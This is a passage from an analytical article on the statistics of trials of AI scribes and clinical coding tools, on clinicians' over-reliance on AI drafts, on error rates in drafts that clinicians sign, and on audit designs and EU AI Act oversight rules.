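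Something similar may have happened to the students in Talwalkar's study. Only 8 of the 47 AI notes said how long the symptoms had lasted in the opening line on the patient's main complaint. After reading the AI note, students submitted fewer fully acceptable versions of this line (16, down from 21) and more unacceptable ones (7, up from 3). Some had probably cut a detail from their own text to match the shorter AI version. The P value was 0.05 and the researchers tested ten parts of the note, so the drop could also be due to chance.

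Researchers could test reliance directly with seeded omissions. They would delete one symptom from an AI draft, give half of the clinicians the complete draft and the other half the shortened one, and count how many in the second group put the symptom back. The clinicians would need to have heard the consultation to know about the missing symptom. A third group writing without a draft would show how many clinicians consider the symptom worth recording.

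## Statistical analysis of many notes from few people

Easy-ICD's 300 coded notes came from only 15 people, and a coder who is slow on one note is likely to be slow on the next. An eleventh note from the same coder therefore adds little information about how fast coders in general work. Chomutare and colleagues nevertheless tested each period's 150 notes as if 150 different people had coded one each. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues call this kind of analysis a "category error" in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026). Treating notes from the same person as independent usually makes confidence intervals too narrow and P values too small when researchers compare separate groups of people.

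### What 150 notes are worth

The size of the problem depends on the within-person correlation, the share of the variation in coding time that comes from differences between people. At 0, two notes by the same coder are no more alike than notes by different coders. At 1, each coder takes the same time over every note. If each person codes m notes,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-person correlation.

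Dividing the number of notes by the design effect gives the number of independent notes that would carry the same information. Each Easy-ICD participant coded 10 notes per period. Chomutare and colleagues don't report the correlation, but if we assume it is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 150 notes carry about as much information as 41 independent ones.

| Within-person correlation | Design effect | 150 notes are worth |
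|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 79 |
| 0.3 (assumed here) | 3.7 | 41 |
| 0.39 (measured at Stanford) | 4.5 | 33 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |

The Stanford value comes from Preiksaitis and colleagues, who found that differences between doctors accounted for 39% of the variation in documentation time. Emergency notes are a different task, but 0.3 doesn't seem extreme by comparison.

A confidence interval widens by a factor of roughly the square root of the design effect. That factor is 1.9 here, so the interval for the 123 seconds saved on long notes would grow from 81–164 seconds to about 43–203. The time saving would still be statistically significant. For accuracy on long notes, the interval would run from about 25 percentage points worse with the tool to 34 points better, which is too wide to be useful.

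### Reworking the Easy-ICD medians

The wider interval allows for chance differences in speed between the two groups, but not for a known difference such as language. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the seven Norwegian coders were in group 1. The protocol assumed that most participants would understand both languages, but people who understand a neighbouring language can still read it more slowly than their own.

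The published medians can illustrate how much this could matter, but the illustration is not a re-analysis, because medians don't add and subtract as neatly as means. Suppose the AI saves the same number of seconds on every note and group 1 is slower than group 2 by a fixed amount.

- On long notes, group 1 worked without AI and group 2 with it. The difference of 270 − 121.5 = 148.5 seconds is the gap plus the saving.
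- On short notes, group 1 had the AI and group 2 didn't. The difference of 119 − 101.5 = 17.5 seconds is the gap minus the saving.

Adding the two equations gives twice the gap, so the gap is 83 seconds and the saving is 65.5 seconds. The medians are therefore compatible with an AI that helps equally on long and short notes.

They are also compatible with many other combinations if the saving may depend on length:

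| Assumed gap between groups | Saving on long notes | Saving on short notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 148.5 s | −17.5 s |
| 40 s | 108.5 s | 22.5 s |
| 83 s | 65.5 s | 65.5 s |
| 120 s | 28.5 s | 102.5 s |

Every row fits the four medians exactly. There are five unknowns (the unaided time for a long note, the same for a short note, the gap between the groups and the two savings), so four medians can't determine them. A gap of 83 seconds seems large, since it would mean that group 1 needed 82% more time than group 2 on short notes. With a smaller gap, the AI would save more time on long notes than on short ones, as Chomutare and colleagues concluded. But the case for a smaller gap rests on plausibility, and the design can't test it.

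The average saving is 65.5 seconds in every row, but this figure still depends on the gap between the groups being the same for both note lengths, and slow readers probably lose more time on long notes. If the gap and the saving are treated as percentages instead, group 1 takes 61% longer than group 2 and the AI cuts coding time by 27%. Chomutare and colleagues report a 46% reduction for long notes.

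Such imbalances are common in small trials. Even with fair random allocation, six or more of the seven Norwegians would end up in the group of nine about once in twelve trials. The software could have prevented this by asking for the participant's country first and alternating group assignment within each country.

### Why the planned paired test would also have gone wrong

The protocol's paired test would have subtracted each coder's time with AI from their time without it, then averaged the results. The difference between the medians is 151 seconds in group 1 and −20 in group 2. With nine coders in group 1 and six in group 2, the average is (9 × 151 − 6 × 20)/15 = 82.6 seconds, compared with 65.5 if the two groups had equal weight. The extra 17 seconds appear because more coders had the AI for the short notes, so the test counts part of the time saved by shorter notes as time saved by the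 AI.

Chomutare and colleagues thus had good reason not to use this test to compare times across lengths. The standard crossover test, which uses the calculation described earlier, avoids the problem by averaging within each group first. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* recommends it over the plain paired test for this reason. It was also readily available, since StatsDirect, one of the two statistics programs used for the trial, has a menu command for it (documented in *Crossover Tests*).

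Both pages use a trial of a bed-wetting drug in 29 children. The standard test gives an estimate of 2.04 extra dry nights per fortnight. In the textbook, adding a term that lets the drug's effect differ between the periods lowers the estimate to 0.45 nights and more than doubles its standard error. The model then has as many terms as group averages. Easy-ICD has the same difficulty, and its periods also differed in note length.

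### How many coders a trial needs

Chomutare and colleagues print this formula for the number of observations per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84) / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The expected effect, d, is in standard deviations, and they chose 0.5. The printed formula gives 11, but they report needing about 32. The numerator should be squared, which gives 2.8² / 0.5² = 31.4, rounded up to 32.

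That number applies to paired data, where each person contributes the difference between two conditions. Naqvi and colleagues get 34 because they add a small-sample correction. For two independent groups, the formula has an additional factor of 2, as *Statistical primer* shows, and the result is 63 per group. Chomutare and colleagues compared independent groups within each period, so 63 is the relevant number.

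The trial had 90 notes in one group and 60 in the other, but with a design effect of 3.7 these are equivalent to about 24 and 16 independent observations. Reaching the 63 per group that the formula requires would take 233 notes per group, or 24 coders with ten notes each. The trial would have needed 48 coders in total and had 15.

Giving each coder more notes would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3 between notes from the same coder, ten notes are equivalent to 2.7 independent notes and a hundred to 3.3, which is almost the upper limit of 1/0.3.

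Comparing each coder's results with and without the AI reduces the required sample far more. According to *Crossover trials*, a crossover needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups, where r is the correlation between a person's results in the two periods. For single notes, r would be 0.3, so the crossover would need 35% as many people. Averages over ten notes are steadier, which raises r to 0.81 and lowers the requirement to about 9%, or roughly five coders instead of 48. That estimate is too low because it assumes every coder benefits equally from the AI. Still, the protocol's 30 participants could well have been enough for a paired analysis of the average saving.

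### A model for coding time

A mixed-effects model can make this comparison and take account of the individual notes as well. For coding time, it could be

log(time) = baseline + condition + period + person + note + remaining variation.

The condition term is the effect of the AI, which can be expressed as a percentage change when time is analysed on a logarithmic scale. The period term accounts for practice and fatigue, and in Easy-ICD also for note length. The person term allows each coder a different baseline speed. The model treats these speeds as a sample from a wider population of coders and estimates how much they vary. The note term does the same for note difficulty, so that one difficult discharge summary doesn't count as 15 separate slow results.

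In this form, the model assumes that the AI changes everyone's time by the same percentage. But in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers found that documentation time fell by 8 to 35% for seven of the nine clinicians and didn't fall for the other two. A model can include a separate AI effect for each person, and without these effects the confidence interval for the average effect is usually too narrow. Estimating how much they vary is difficult with 15 people and harder with nine.

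The same scribe study also shows that ignoring which clinician handled each consultation can hide an effect. When the researchers treated the 169 consultations as independent, they estimated that the scribe saved 0.74 minutes of documentation per consultation (P = 0.07). A mixed-effects model that accounted for the clinician and for whether the patient was new estimated a saving of 0.8 minutes (P = 0.04). Each clinician had worked both with and without the scribe, so differences in speed between clinicians were mostly noise, which the model removed. In Easy-ICD's comparisons within a period, by contrast, each coder worked under only one condition, so differences between coders are part of the uncertainty about the AI's effect.

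A simpler check, which needs no model, is to calculate one average per coder and compare the nine averages in one group with the six in the other. If every coder with the AI were faster than every coder without it, a rank test would give P = 0.0004, so 15 people can be enough for a convincing result. Smaller groups may not be. In the second stage of the study by Levy and colleagues, three users had no suggestions and four had the standard ones. Even if all four had done worse than all three, the same test would give P = 0.057, so no difference between those two groups could have reached the usual 5% threshold.

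### A model for accepted suggestions

Acceptance is a yes-or-no outcome, so the model predicts its odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". For a comparison between conditions, the outcome is whether the saved record contains the suggested code, as in the influence measure described earlier. The terms for person, note and period stay the same, and the condition is whether the coder saw the list. The researcher also adds a term for whether the suggestion was right and lets the effect of the list differ between right and wrong suggestions.

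Suppose coders save 80% of the right codes when they see the list and 70% when they don't, and save 15% of the wrong codes with the list and 3% without it. The list then multiplies the odds of saving a right code by 1.7 and the odds of saving a wrong one by 5.7. The second ratio sounds alarming, so a report should also give the percentages, which rise by 12 points for wrong codes and 10 for right ones.

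Decisions about suggestions on the same list also influence each other. A coder who has accepted K35.80 for appendicitis has no reason to accept K37 as well. One coder's decisions on a single note are therefore not independent, and a statistical model can partly account for this with a term for each combination of coder and note.

Yes-or-no outcomes also contain less information than times. In an example from *Crossover trials*, 67 patients each received a drug and a placebo, and the outcome was a normal or abnormal heart tracing. Only the 13 patients whose result differed between the two periods contributed to the estimate of the drug's effect. The mixed-effects model gave an odds ratio of 3.5 or 3.2, depending on a technical setting, with a confidence interval from about 0.9 to more than 11. Similarly, a coder who accepts every suggestion, or none, provides little information about what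 changes acceptance.

### The Kaohsiung sessions

Dai and colleagues analysed 10,688 coding sessions "as independent observations", but the schedule assigned each of ten coders a way of working for a week at a time. Over 13 weeks, there were at most 130 coder-weeks, with about 82 records in each. All the records in a coder-week share the same coder and the same week's workload, so the P values below 0.001 rest on far fewer than 10,688 independent comparisons.

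The direction of the error is hard to predict. Every coder worked under all four conditions, so differences in personal speed may have added noise and made the analysis overstate the uncertainty, as in the scribe study. But shared weekly conditions and unequal benefits from the AI would make it understate the uncertainty. The conditions were also imperfectly balanced, so if the faster coders happened to do more of their work with AI, part of their speed would count as time saved by the AI.

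A mixed-effects model with terms for coder, week and coder-week would deal with most of this. The week term removes the calendar effect described earlier, because the model then compares AI and manual sessions from the same week. This comparison needs both kinds of session, so records from December, when coders used AI for 91% of summaries, would each carry only a little over a third of the weight of an October record. Most of the evidence would therefore come from the first weeks, when the coders had the least experience with the AI. Preiksaitis and colleagues included a week term as one of their checks.

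The number of people matters even more for the satisfaction ratings. Dai and colleagues compared 1,947 ratings by the coders' generation, certification, education and experience. These characteristics are the same for all of a coder's ratings, so each comparison is between a few of the ten coders, and one dissatisfied coder can make a whole generation look dissatisfied. Dai and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory.

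### Sessions left out of the analysis

Strict alternation would have put nine of Easy-ICD's 17 participants in one group and eight in the other, but the analysis included nine from group 1 and six from group 2. Both missing participants must therefore have been in group 2, which started with the AI. One had incomplete logs, and the other was assigned to the group but went no further. Neither reason suggests that the AI caused the loss, but the group lost a quarter of its members.

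Discarding interrupted sessions could bias a larger trial. At the median times, all 20 notes would take group 1 about 65 minutes and group 2 about 37, so group 1 has more time in which to be interrupted. Its slowest coders would be the most likely to drop out, which would make unaided work on long notes look faster than it is, and the trial would understate the time saved. A mixed-effects model can use the notes that someone finished before stopping, which reduces the loss of data.

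Kaohsiung's analysis left out the coder who refused to use the AI screen, so its results apply only to coders willing to use that screen. It also dropped 14% of the records at the quality checks, in addition to trimming extreme times. Reporting these exclusions separately for AI and manual sessions would show whether they affected one condition more than the other.

### Testing several outcomes

Chomutare and colleagues tested time and accuracy on long and short notes, which makes four tests. If the AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0125 here. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first P value above its threshold.

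Chomutare and colleagues state that they made no such correction. It would not have changed their conclusions, because the P value for time on long notes was below 0.001 and the other three results were already non-significant. It also would not have solved the larger problem, which is that the tests treat notes from the same coder as independent. A correction for four tests assumes that each P value is valid, and that requires accounting for which notes came from the same coder.

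Interaction logs increase the risk of false positives from multiple testing, because researchers can calculate dozens of outcomes from them, such as searches, deletions, time to the first selection, and acceptance by rank or experience. With 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Researchers usually guard against this by naming one main outcome and its analysis before collecting data, and labelling the rest as exploratory.

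## What usage data show about human checking in routine care

Unlike researchers who plant errors in an AI's output, a hospital that uses a scribe or a coding tool every day doesn't know which suggestions are wrong. Its log may show that a clinician signed a draft without changing a word, spent ten seconds on it, or edited half as much as last year. Each of these can mean that people have stopped checking, but each would also happen if the tool were very good.

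### Unedited drafts, quick signatures and falling edit rates

A clinician may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they haven't read it. Guo and colleagues found in interviews that clinicians often use the scribe only for sections they consider reliable, which would also leave them less to correct.

The four "minimal editors" at Irvine each had more than ten drafted sections and changed none of them. If half of all sections needed no change, and sections were independent, the chance of eleven in a row needing none would be about 1 in 2,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for four such runs among 207 clinicians. Cho and colleagues attribute differences in editing to personal style and risk tolerance. These four may have read everything and left clumsy sentences in, or they may not have read the drafts.

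Very short review times are better evidence that a clinician hasn't read a note. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read, so a clinician who opens it and signs ten seconds later hasn't read it in that time. The clinician may have read it earlier, perhaps while the patient was still in the room. Researchers can check this with a log that records every opening of the draft. If all the openings together last ten seconds, the clinician can at most have skimmed the note. Such brief review may have more to do with schedules than with carelessness. The trade publication TechTarget reports a concern that hospitals will expect more work from clinicians who have a scribe, leaving them less protected time for review.

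Edit rates can fall because the vendor has improved the software, because clinicians have learned to say their findings aloud so that the scribe picks them up, or because clinicians have come to trust the drafts and check them less closely. A drop on the day of a software update suggests that the software changed the rate. A slow decline between updates suggests that clinicians' behavior changed, but it doesn't show whether they have become better at using the scribe or less careful.

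The average can fall even when nobody changes how they edit. Suppose ten clinicians change 40% of the words in their drafts and ten others change 10%, for an average of 25%. If five of the heavy editors get tired of correcting drafts and stop using the scribe, the average drops to 20%. A hospital should therefore follow the same clinicians over time. It also needs to know how many errors the drafts contain. If experts find as many errors in December's drafts as in June's, but the same clinicians correct half as many, checking has got worse.

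### The pilot at UC Davis

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024 was one of the few to collect both error ratings and edit rates. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. Participants rated 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits and usually on the same day. They checked each draft for four kinds of error and scored the harm each could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

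| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have written | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination, something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion, something discussed but misattributed or wrongly included | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious. In one draft the scribe wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and in another it added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

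The 23 serious errors occurred in 19 drafts (5.3%). Taylor and colleagues call the other 94.7% free from significant errors. That label is generous, because some of those drafts contain errors of severity 3, such as a false statement that the patient was taking methadone. Only 68% of the drafts received a perfect score.

A physician who was at the visit knows things that an outside reviewer can't, but won't notice that a draft omits a symptom they have also forgotten. Personal preference can instead raise the number of omissions reported, because the survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included. Most participants also rated fewer drafts than the 20 they had agreed to, with a median of 11, and they may not have chosen typical ones.

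The scribe's vendor supplied the edit data, using this formula:

share retained = 1 − (words added + words substituted + words deleted) / words in the final note.

Taylor and colleagues converted this into the percentage of words changed by dividing by the length of the final note, which makes cuts count for more than additions. Cutting a 300-word draft to 200 words is a change of 100/200, or 50%, while expanding a 200-word draft to 300 is a change of 100/300, or 33%.

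Because of technical problems, the vendor could provide this figure for only 960 notes. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and the middle half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

This spread is weak evidence of which specialties had the worst drafts. In otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), physicians changed a median of 34.4% of words, about four times as much as in family practice, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. They may have rewritten accurate drafts to suit their specialty, or they may have been lenient raters. A hospital that treated heavy editing as a warning of faulty drafts would have flagged otolaryngology despite these scores. The pilot included only three otolaryngologists, with edit data for 21 of their notes.

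### Eight notes in a thousand

The worst case is a draft with a serious error that the physician signs unchanged. Taylor and colleagues don't report how often this happened, because they didn't link the ratings to the edit data note by note. If serious errors and unedited signatures were independent, the share would be

0.053 × 0.149 = 0.0079,

or about 8 notes in 1,000. Across the pilot's 7,545 notes, that would be about 60.

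It is only a convenient assumption that whether a draft contains a serious error is independent of whether the physician edits it. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 53 contain a serious error and physicians leave about 149 unedited. The number of drafts in both groups could be anywhere from 0, if physicians changed something in every draft with a serious error, to about 53, if they signed all of those drafts unchanged.

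The true figure could be below 8 because noticing an error is a reason to edit, and because many unedited notes probably come from short, simple visits, where the scribe has less to get wrong. The figure could be above 8 if errors and haste often occur together. *For the record* reports that speech recognition gets worse in noisy rooms with several speakers, and a crowded, noisy clinic may also leave a physician less time to read. The physicians who rated the drafts may also have missed errors, in which case more than 53 drafts in 1,000 were seriously flawed.

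The definition of an error matters even more. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and had an AI model search the 565 drafts for errors. Two models, including the one that did the search, then tried to refute each possible error it had rated as important, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the drafts. In some of these errors, two of the products described physical examinations that couldn't have happened because the consultations were by telephone.

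Fox and colleagues then repeated the review on about a fifth of the notes, using the same model and evidence but a more lenient instruction for upholding candidate errors. The share upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The 5.3% at UC Davis likewise depends on what the participating physicians considered serious.

### Errors that remain after editing

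If 8 of the 53 seriously flawed drafts go out unedited, physicians change something in the other 45, but not necessarily the error. In Biro's simulation of replies to patients, at least a third of the doctors who edited a flawed draft left its planted error in place. At that rate, 15 of the 45 edited notes would still contain a serious error, almost twice the number of unedited ones. The UC Davis physicians probably caught more errors because, unlike the doctors in the simulation, they had seen their patients. Even so, a count of unedited notes could easily miss most of the errors that reach the record.

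Small and colleagues found that edited AI summaries contained more false statements, which they call the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The senior doctors who compared the summaries attributed many of these statements to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. Editors can easily miss such errors because each fact in the sentence may be correct.

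*For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may help less with scribe drafts, because a scribe's omissions are harder to notice than misheard words, which often look odd on the page.

Even an edit that a physician considers important may not improve the note by other people's standards. In the simulated consultations of *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, physicians reported a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases, but independent evaluators saw no significant benefit from the edits.

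### Auditing a random sample

To find out how well clinicians check drafts in routine care, a hospital can draw signed notes at random and have experts compare the draft and the signed version with a recording of the visit. The experts, who shouldn't know how long the clinician took, record which errors the clinician removed, missed or introduced. The hospital then links their findings to the log and tests whether unedited or quickly signed notes contain more errors. For coding software, a senior coder can recode a random sample of saved records without seeing the suggestions, and the hospital can then use the log to identify which wrong codes came from the AI.

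Such an audit has to be fairly large. At the UC Davis error rate, 1,000 notes would include about 53 drafts with serious errors. If half of those errors remained after signing, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 37% to 63%.

A hospital can learn more about suspicious notes by sampling them more heavily, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose experts audit 300 unedited and 300 edited notes and find serious errors in 4% and 2% of them. If 14.9% of all notes are unedited, the overall rate is

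0.149 × 4% + 0.851 × 2% = 2.3%.

In this invented example, unedited notes are twice as likely as edited ones to contain a serious error. But clinicians edit most notes, so about three quarters of the notes with serious errors are edited, and checking only unedited notes would miss them.

Several studies have done part of this. In the Hawaiian pilot, Harvey and colleagues had clinicians audit random notes, but only their own. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an Australian outpatient department, compared clinicians' notes with AI notes for the same appointments, but it covered only 18 pairs, which the researchers had to collect before the scribe trial began. According to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, 9 of 11 rehabilitation discharge summaries sampled for safety contained an error that a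 therapist needed to verify. Song and colleagues came closest in method by tracing errors from drafts into finished notes, but they did so in an experiment.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, collected far more data. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes Kaiser's ten-week pilot in 2024, which covered 63,000 visits. Clinicians gave star ratings for 14% of the visits, and 78% of those ratings were four or five stars. They also returned 1,252 questionnaires about the drafts, and two staff members read more than 3,600 comments. The vendor used this feedback to improve the software. The feedback is much less useful for measuring vigilance, because clinicians can't report errors they overlook.

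None of these studies links its log to an independent audit of signed notes from routine care. One obstacle is that hospitals often don't keep the recordings. Kaiser Permanente, for instance, produces a transcript but doesn't keep the audio, and the transcript can contain the same misheard words as the draft. A hospital that plans an audit therefore has to arrange consent and storage for a sample of recordings in advance.

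### What official guidance asks for

Health authorities mostly treat the clinician's review as the safeguard. According to an Australian health department document quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*, quality assurance "relies on clinicians reviewing scribe outputs for accuracy" before they upload a note.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians to check every output promptly, ideally during the visit or as it ends, and states that they remain responsible for the record. It warns of automation bias, including failing to act on something the AI missed. It also calls for continual monitoring, since vendors can update a tool without users noticing.

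The Commission's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) applies this advice to scribes. Clinicians should look for hallucinations and missing information, keep notes on how the scribe performs and discuss those notes with colleagues. Both documents give individual clinicians sensible advice, but they offer hospitals no way to find out whether clinicians follow it. Neither recommends a random audit or explains how to interpret edit rates.

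Guidance for researchers recommends reporting more data. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support. The guideline's 17 AI-specific items include agreement between users and the AI, and errors by either, both of which researchers need to judge reliance.

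Studies often omit these items. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review of six clinical evaluations, found that two assessed agreement and none reported whether errors had occurred. DECIDE-AI best suits tools that advise on care, so researchers studying AI scribes or billing software may not think to use it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

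Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. The article doesn't set a minimum for how often they must catch errors.

Many scribes and coding tools will probably fall outside the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a medical device is high-risk only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A scribe that only summarises a conversation may not be a medical device, while one that proposes diagnoses or treatments is more likely to be.

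The Act also lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft guidelines exclude appointment software and tools that transcribe emergency calls from that category. Ordinary note-drafting and coding software seems even less like triage. However, the guidelines are not final, and a product's classification depends on its intended purpose.

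Article 14 doesn't yet apply even to high-risk tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
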